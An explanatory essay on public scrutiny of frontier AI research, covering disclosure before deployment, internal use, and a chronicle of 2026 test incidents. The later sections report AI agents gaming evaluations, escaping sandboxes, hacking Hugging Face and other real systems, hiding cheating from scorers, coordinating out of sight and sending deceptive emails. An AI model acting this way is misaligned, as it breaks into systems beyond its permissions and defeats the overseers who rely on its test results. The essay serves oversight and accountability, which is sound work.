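# Public Scrutiny of AI Research: The Case for Knowing What Systems Can Do Before They Are Deployed

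## What is public scrutiny of AI research, and what is there to watch?

Public scrutiny of AI research means that people outside the companies doing the research continually examine it and publish their findings for anyone to read. A few companies do most of this research, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. They build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They train and test a model, and often use it themselves, for weeks or months before anyone outside can try it.

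In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) treat AI governance as partly an information problem. Customers, campaigners and legislators all need reliable facts about a model, and its developer holds most of them. They consider reliable information "close to a necessary condition" for good governance, though far from sufficient. They use "external scrutiny" to mean audits, tests and research by people the developer does not employ. This scrutiny can stay private, and it becomes public scrutiny when the findings reach everyone else.

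The case for public scrutiny rests partly on how many people these systems affect. CTV News reported on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI counted more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses across its products. By early December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). ChatGPT, the first of those products for consumers, launched only in November 2022. All these counts are OpenAI's own, and they measure reach better than dependence, because a weekly user may have asked for only one recipe that week. They also leave out people who don't use the products themselves but whose employer or bank does.

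### The life of one model

Heron is an imaginary model that an imaginary laboratory builds in 2026. The dates are also invented, though real models have moved at about this pace.

Heron's training begins on 5 January. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well and, in later rounds, completes tasks well. The staff in charge know which data and how much computing power they plan to use, and what they hope to get, but nobody knows yet what Heron will be able to do. Outsiders may not know that Heron exists.

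Internal tests begin on 2 March, on an unfinished version of Heron. The testers run capability evaluations, usually scored sets of tasks, and soon they and their managers know some of what Heron can do. At this point the public learns of it only if the laboratory volunteers the news, as OpenAI did with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, the company announced that a few days of tests on Astra had given it cause for alarm. It had reached that conclusion only the night before.

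Internal deployment begins on 16 March, when the laboratory's own staff start using Heron for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. They learn things about it that test scores don't convey. The laboratory may also let an outside evaluator examine the model, but the public still has no information about it. In one real case, Anthropic staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

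Internal use is the hardest stage to see into. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), when a public product misbehaves, the problem becomes visible and the company often fixes it. Internal use has no such outside check. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that internal use may be temporary or may last for a model's whole life. A laboratory could therefore work for years with a model stronger than anything it sells and never release it.

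On 27 April, the laboratory begins a limited release, giving Heron to selected customers and publishing a system card. Anyone can now read about Heron, but only those customers can check what they read. Mythos Preview was released this way to partners doing defensive security work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Astra went first to business users in a programme called Daybreak, on 3 September.

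General release comes on 15 June, perhaps in steps. OpenAI, for example, brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's paid plans first and set 8 October 2026 for the free ones, according to *OpenAI met GPT-6 à la disposition des 1,2 milliard d'utilisateurs de ChatGPT* (2026). Knowledge of what the system can do spreads fast after release, because millions of people try things that no tester thought of.

People who try a released model may not have access to everything the model can do. Someone who uses Heron for a month in July, for example, learns only about the version on sale. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Constantin noted that both versions of Astra, the one for business users and the one that OpenAI planned for paying subscribers, block its most advanced hacking abilities.

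Fifteen weeks pass between Heron's first tests and its general release. For the first eight weeks, the public has no account of Heron unless the laboratory chooses to give one or somebody leaks one.

### Why the maker has to test its own model

A programmer can learn what an ordinary program does by reading its code, because somebody wrote the lines that sort the list or send the email. The code behind a language model specifies how to train and run it, but much the same code can produce a weak model or a strong one, depending on the data and computing power. The model's abilities lie in its parameters, which are numbers that no person chose and that nobody can read as a list of skills.

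Suppose that Heron's training data include a lot of software and many discussions of software bugs. Heron will probably pick up some ability to find security flaws, though nobody programmed that ability into it. To measure this ability, testers give Heron a program with a security flaw, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps the model from affecting anything outside), and see whether it finds the flaw. They then repeat the test with harder programs.

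Failure in such a test is weaker evidence than success, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Anderljung and colleagues write that nobody can know a system's exact capabilities before evaluating it, but that evaluators can make a forecast by studying smaller models of the same kind or inspecting the training data. They suggest that regulators use this forecast to set the level of scrutiny, then correct it as the results come in.

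OpenAI grades its models against a "Critical" threshold for hacking. Roughly, a model crosses it by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal alone. In its first statement about Astra, on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. This was an odd statement because it described the state of the evidence. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI had been preparing for this question since 2023, and it still needed 25 days to get from a suspicion to a conclusion about its own product.

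Tests sometimes become too easy to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined how Anthropic had judged the danger of its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, meaning that they scored so near the top that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its staff. People who use a model every day do know something about it, but the opinions of 16 people who all work for the company are a thin basis for such an important judgement.

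Short tests also miss what happens over long stretches of work. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had worried beforehand about long tasks on networked computers, which were hard to test in a day.

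Anderljung and colleagues note that users who worded requests cleverly or connected earlier models to other software discovered many abilities after release that the developers had missed. A model that seemed harmless at release could prove dangerous years later. A developer may therefore be honest about what its model can do and still be wrong, and it may also have reasons not to look very hard. Both are reasons to have more people, with different expertise and motives, examine the model.

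### What there is to watch

Test scores attract most of the attention, since they are easy to print and compare. They are one item among six.

| What outsiders could watch | A question they might ask | When the laboratory can first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | What will the laboratory train next, and what result would make it stop? | Before training |
| Experiments | Which training runs are under way, and what isolates them from the internet? | During training |
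| Test results | How well does the model do on tasks that resemble AI research? | From the first internal tests |
| Internal uses | How long does the model work with no person steering it? | From internal deployment |
| Incidents | Has the model acted outside its permitted limits, and who noticed? | At any time from training onwards |
| Effects after release | Who uses the model, for what, and with what harm or benefit? | Months or years after release |

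Outsiders can study at least some of an AI system's effects after release without anyone's permission. For everything else, they depend on the laboratory's goodwill, a legal duty to disclose, or a leak.

Laboratories do release some information about their experiments. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and restarted one large run on 28 August. It paused the training because agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

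Internal uses of a model are harder for outsiders to picture, and the word "internal" can mislead because these uses may involve thousands of people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, which roughly 50,000 people could access. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on any of the platforms' traffic. The public learned of this from Anthropic's risk report, a document in which a developer periodically sets out its argument about the dangers of all its models. Ordinary users could not have noticed the lapse because it did not occur in the product they used.

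*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a useful disclosure about internal use would contain, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Some items are quite specific, such as the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, the share of the laboratory's own computing that goes to its internal models, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the monitors that watch it. A laboratory could report many of these items with a number or a sentence. Some of this information would also interest competitors, so the paper proposes publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

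### Who is told, and what they are given

That division involves three audiences, and informing one does not inform the others. The public is everyone, including journalists, academics and rival companies. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the developer. An evaluator under contract is an outside organisation that sees what the developer has agreed to show it.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR, but not the public, unredacted copies of the report and of a draft internal review of it. METR later assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used. In the public version, *Frontier Risk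 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave the helpful but, for readers, unverifiable assurance that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Regulators can also know things the public does not. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Charnock and colleagues class these summaries as non-public reports. Developers can tell the public some things early, as OpenAI did when it published its suspicion about Astra before testing by government agencies and safety organisations.

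Forms of public scrutiny also differ in whether outsiders get information about a model, access to the model itself, or a say in what the developer does with it.

A laboratory can describe a model to the public without letting anyone outside use it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, which it calls Model 2, and has no plans to release it. The public therefore cannot check Anthropic's description by testing the model.

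The US government's review of AI models before release is voluntary, as Constantin pointed out. Its framework expressly disclaims preclearance, the power to approve a product before it goes on sale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had reviewed Astra and requested no changes. If officials had wanted changes, the framework would have given them no power to delay the release.

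Governments can also have a say in AI research without being well informed about it. They can pass laws that bind the laboratories, but they generally lack basic visibility into internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, but Constantin reported that this power begins only once a model is on the market. By then, the laboratory's staff would have been using Heron for weeks.

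Even finding out who currently has a say can be hard. "Frontier AI has no single centre of control," according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes that each laboratory publish a map of its governance and a register of its decisions. These documents would identify who can stop a model without revealing to competitors how to build one.

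## Why should people know what a system can do before it is deployed?

Companies normally keep unfinished products private, and most people think they have every right to. Anyone who wants AI laboratories to reveal what their models can do before deploying them has to explain why these laboratories should be treated differently. Four arguments try to explain this, and they rest on different premises, so a reader may accept one and reject the rest.

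| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody should impose a serious risk on other people without their consent. People cannot consent to a risk they have never heard of. Developers of frontier models impose such risks, even on people who never use their products. | Developers should tell people about the risks before creating them. |
| Preparation | Some abilities of a new model let people do damage that others could prevent. Prevention takes weeks or months of work. Nobody can start that work without knowing about the ability. | Developers should announce such an ability well before outsiders can use it. |
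| Judgement | Developers make mistakes about their own models, and they profit when the verdict is favourable. Outsiders can catch some of the mistakes if they see the evidence. | Developers should publish the evidence before they act on it. |
| Debate | Citizens should have a say in decisions that affect everyone. They need the facts to say anything useful. Deployment settles many of these decisions in practice. | The facts should reach the public before deployment. |

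### Consent to risk

The consent argument seems to rule out too much, including driving, since drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them. If a laboratory needed the agreement of everyone its model might harm, a single refusal could stop it. Informing people also doesn't amount to getting their consent, because someone who reads a system card and dislikes what is in it has no way to decline the risk.

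Researchers who experiment on people have long faced a smaller version of this problem, because some experiments fail if the subjects know about them. One such experiment, which used AI, caused an outcry in 2025.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of these comments. For each post, the Zurich team's software generated sixteen candidate replies, ranked them with a language model and posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. Some replies drew on another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their old posts. In about 43% of the comments,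 the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed some of the invented identities, among them a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also published the researchers' explanation that revealing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university judged the risks minimal, although the lead researcher received a formal warning. A researcher at Cornell University asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer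 trusted that they were talking to people.

Researchers may sometimes study people without their consent, under conditions that the bioethicist Samia Hurst set out in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study must carry no more than the risks of daily life. There must be no other way to answer the question, and the answer must be worth having. The researchers must tell participants what they did and why as soon as they can, and let them withdraw their data. Researchers working inside a community also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school's administration. Hurst thought that an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably broke the risk condition, but admitted that she might not have foreseen this if she had been on the ethics committee.

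Later experiments undermine the Zurich team's defence, which depended on there being no other way to do the research. All the participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent, though nobody told them whether they were arguing with a person or an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of them got a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They knew they were in a study, but not everything it would involve. The Reddit moderators wrote that they would have refused permission, so the Zurich study probably was unfeasible on that forum, but that is a poor reason for not asking them.

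People can therefore agree in advance to a kind of risk without knowing every detail, and somebody with a duty to protect them can agree or refuse on their behalf. For a frontier model, legislators and regulators make that decision, and they can't weigh a risk that a laboratory has kept from them. The comparison is loose, because the Reddit users were the subjects of an experiment, while most people at risk from a frontier model are bystanders, like the neighbours of a chemical plant. Still, the moderators could have said no if they had been asked, and publishing a model's abilities doesn't give the public that power. Anyone who takes consent seriously must therefore want both disclosure and somebody with the authority to stop the model.

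### Time to prepare

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

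Anthropic announced this publicly but released the model to only a few organisations. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it for defensive work, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could scan their code with it. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a sort of fingerprint that hid the details but would let it prove later what it had known in April.

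Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports in its 22 May update that the company and its partners had used the time to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, had fixed only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but the maintainers were also short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

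The totals are Anthropic's own, and the model assigned some of the severity ratings. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that rating for 62%, or more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software.

Someone could argue from this success that the public didn't need to hear about Mythos at all, because only people who can fix software can act on the warning, and some of the others who hear it are criminals.

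Anthropic had to guess who should have access to the model. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect American banks and power plants, had no access, though some other agencies were using the model. Access didn't solve everything either. Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders had privately complained that the White House's cyber office had not briefed them properly on using the model. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It acknowledged that its first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need similar tools.

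European institutions waited longer for access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks rely on. No European institution could see the findings. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic had earlier declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a later version, Mythos 5, three months after selected partners did. Anthropic was not the only cause of the delay, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of wrangling over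 terms and an American export restriction that forced the company to switch the model off for a time.

No company can list everyone who has something to protect, and a public warning reaches people the company would miss. Three weeks after the announcement, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center issued *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that anyone could pass on. A hospital still needs the model, or a supplier who has it, to find the flaws in its software. News of an ability can also help attackers, sometimes more than it helps defenders, but in this case Anthropic disclosed the ability while withholding most of the flaws.

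### Developers as judges of their own models

In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and its tests failed to catch that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* says outside experts might have spotted this mistake. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

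The people who decide that a model is ready work for the company that will sell it, which is a conflict of interest even if no one gives in to it. One missed fault doesn't show that the company missed it because it wanted to make money, or that outsiders would have done better.

A developer could deal with this by hiring an auditor to check the evidence in private, and then correcting any mistakes. But if the evidence were published, people with a different stake in the model might ask about things that neither the developer nor the auditor had considered. The Zurich experiment suggests why private review may not be enough. The university's ethics commission had authorised a plan to test arguments based on values. The researchers then switched to arguments tailored to each person and, according to the CMV Mod Team, did not consult the commission first. The forum's moderators would have objected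 at once, but they did not know about the approval or the change.

Public findings also help readers judge whether a company is exaggerating what its model can do. A company that announces a frighteningly capable model may be advertising it, and a sceptical reader in April 2026 could have wondered whether Anthropic was doing so. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed a step up over earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack and took over a simulated company network.

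That network had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so nobody could tell from the result how the model would do against a well-guarded one. Publishing the result and its limits gave people who suspected Anthropic of boasting contrary evidence from testers who weren't selling the model, and gave people inclined to panic a reason to wait, which a private audit would not have done.

### Informed debate

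Transformer reports that the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball think society cannot deliberate about rules for AI if the public and many experts "have no idea what is being built".

However, companies launch products that change everyone's life, such as the smartphone, without a public debate or vote first. A debate about an unfinished model might also be driven by fear and lead to worse rules than no debate would.

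The debate over reviewing AI models before release is already under way. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) noted that by June 2026, federal proposals in the United States differed over whether this review should be voluntary or compulsory. Legislators will decide such questions whether or not they know what the newest models can do, and secrecy makes it easier for fear to spread. People need the facts early enough to influence a decision, though this doesn't require a vote on each model.

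Most Americans say they want AI developers to disclose the results of safety testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The survey asked about rules that would make developers "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". 55% strongly supported such rules, 34% supported them and 11% opposed them. Independent review before deployment also had 89% support. The published answers don't include "not sure", which probably raised both figures, and the wording mentioned no cost.

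In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development.

Public support for federal oversight of AI varies a good deal with how the question is worded. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, in which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tried eight wordings. A majority supported oversight under all eight, but support ranged from 78% down to 59% and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The questionnaire (AI Policy Institute, 2026) described such tests as letting government experts "test the most advanced AI models before release", which is closer to the present question than most of the wordings that drew more support.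 Polls can only establish what people want, so the other premises have to establish whether people are entitled to it.

### Why testing at release comes too late

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, argues that a powerful AI model can endanger people other than its customers while it is still inside the company. Most discussion of testing instead treats release as the start of the danger. That approach makes sense for crash tests on cars and choking tests on toys, because the main danger is to the customer, who is safe until the sale.

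METR had three dangers in mind. Thieves could steal the model's parameters and use them without the company's safeguards. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could, even during training, pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The last danger sounded speculative to many people when METR wrote this, but in 2026 several AI agents broke out of their test environments.

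Suppose the laboratory does not test Heron until 27 April, when the limited release begins. By then, staff will have used it for real work for six weeks, and its parameters will have been at risk of theft for months. Theft is the hardest of these dangers to end, because a company can stop internal misuse by switching the model off, but it has to guard the parameters for as long as it keeps them.

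METR therefore wanted laboratories to forecast what their models will be able to do, test them before widespread internal use, and tell the public how they make decisions about risk. It still considered tests before release necessary, though insufficient. It also conceded that secrecy brings some security, since a model that nobody has heard of is harder to target. All this applies only to powerful models, because the theft of a simple tool like a spelling checker would not call for a public warning.

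Of the four arguments, the one from consent is the one that METR's reasoning extends most directly to internal deployment. METR wrote that laboratories that build models in secret put people at risk without their "knowledge or consent", and this is as true of a model used internally as of one on sale. The preparation argument also applies, because defenders have no launch date to work towards when a model is stolen. The debate argument applies too, since a laboratory might gain enormous power from a model that it never sells. METR wanted the public to understand enough to "give input or prepare". The three dangers it described add little to the argument about developers' judgement, because a laboratory could judge its model perfectly and still have it stolen.

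### What the public can judge, and what nobody can know yet

All these arguments are for showing people evidence that most of them can't evaluate, and many of them know they can't. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% answered that they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A table of test scores would be of little use to them.

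But they don't have to read it themselves. Journalists, academics and campaigners can read it for them, as they already do with company accounts. An ordinary Reddit user could feel cheated by a single AI-written comment, but Jaidka and Ahmed were able to count the tactics in 1,532 of them, only because the moderators had released the archive. Go-betweens do make mistakes. California's bulletin gave the launch date of Mythos Preview as 14 April, which was a week too late. Anyone can correct such a mistake by checking the original announcement, if there is one.

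A harder objection to answer is that many abilities and effects appear only when large numbers of people use a system. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and still wrongly expected almost everyone in the persuasion group to encounter its arguments about basic income. After five weeks only a third had, because the subject so rarely came up. The team then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the arguments.

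Over the eight weeks, opinions moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. Anyone who had run only the short test would have overestimated the effect of ordinary use about tenfold. This partly supports the Zurich researchers' argument that experiments in artificial settings could not settle how persuasive AI is elsewhere. Tests can also underestimate a system, as happened when users found abilities in earlier models that the developers had missed.

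Before deploying a system, the developer should publish what it knows about the system, what it has tested and what it has not. A rule that demanded complete knowledge would forbid deployment altogether, because complete knowledge before deployment is impossible. Patients in a drug trial can still consent to unknown side effects if their doctors admit that some are unknown, and a bank can prepare for an attack that is only probable. For critics, the list of what nobody has tested may be the most useful part, because they can use it to decide where to look.

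If METR is right about the dangers of internal use, the laboratory should publish its statement on Heron by 16 March, when its staff start working with the system. After two weeks of tests, the laboratory might write that Heron finds flaws in small programs, that it has done well on tasks of up to a day, and that nobody has tested it on longer tasks or against a defended network. An outsider who read this could ask why the staff are about to give Heron jobs that last a week.

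## What did the AI test incidents of 2026 reveal about unseen experiments?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. By the end of September, the public had also heard about incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, and several more at OpenAI. All of these incidents arose from experiments the public could not see. Their timelines show who knew about each one, how soon they knew, and how long it took everyone else to find out.

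### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The agents escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

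Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which the staff on call traced to agents taking ExploitGym. OpenAI admits in its technical report that these staff advised against stopping the test as unnecessary. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal server and it failed. The managers who dealt with the failure either did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

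Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking, so the staff used a model they could run on their own machines.

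OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Its agents were still running, now inside OpenAI's research systems, where they set off an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the two companies had been investigating the same break-in, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

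This first account was wrong about the motive. OpenAI announced that the models had been trying to steal the test answers. The next day, in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) pieced the story together from three public documents and repeated OpenAI's explanation, having no other evidence.

A better explanation came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and METR published a 91-page report with Redwood Research, another research organisation. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages, 700 of which had joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents could already produce an answer to any task before they attacked, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to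 hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to evade, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, so the mistake is forgivable. But hiding the cheating is the more worrying motive, because a developer can't learn much from tests if its models tamper with the marking.

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) repeats the assurance in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* that nothing important was held back unless noted. However, OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, after the warnings of May and June. The only account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June is therefore OpenAI's own. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight,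 some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Cases at other laboratories

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the first of them in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

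The incidents resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs some of its tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular had left the connection open. At least at first, the models took the real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after concluding in its written reasoning that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

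ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a fourth case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside machine in January. Anthropic's July review missed it because the company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. Staff found the case in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside inspection by METR.

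Outside testers had accidents too. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute disclosed 19 actions that two models had taken against real people and organisations during its tests in July, such as sending deceptive emails. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had found a case much like Anthropic's, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the test.

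Meta's case is harder to date. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose systems hacked other organisations. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) also includes Meta among the laboratories that disclosed such hacking during tests. Meta's case was public by 8 August, when two commentators mentioned it in Fortune.

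### The German wiki

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used it to swap tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The activity began in May. The site's moderator started deleting pages in June, and the agents made backup pages.

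Independent researchers discovered all this in late August by searching the open web. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Four people said that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the edits. The company considered the case similar to others it had already disclosed, pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to publish its own framework. The European Commission said it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. A member of Congress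 complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked in the summer about cases similar to the one involving Hugging Face.

ITPro described Reuters' findings on ten other sites, including a chemistry teacher's website, where the agents' messages resembled spam more than hacking. On 10 September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites.

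### How long the public waited

The delays in this table run from the start of each incident to the first public account of it. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Who told the public, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's part |
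| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, by September | Over 6 months |
| AI Security Institute's tests | July | The institute | The institute, 4 August | Up to 5 weeks |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | July | Irregular | OpenAI, 4 August | Up to 5 weeks |
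| Meta's case | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, by 8 August | Unclear |
| German wiki | From May | The wiki's moderator, June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 3 to 4 months |

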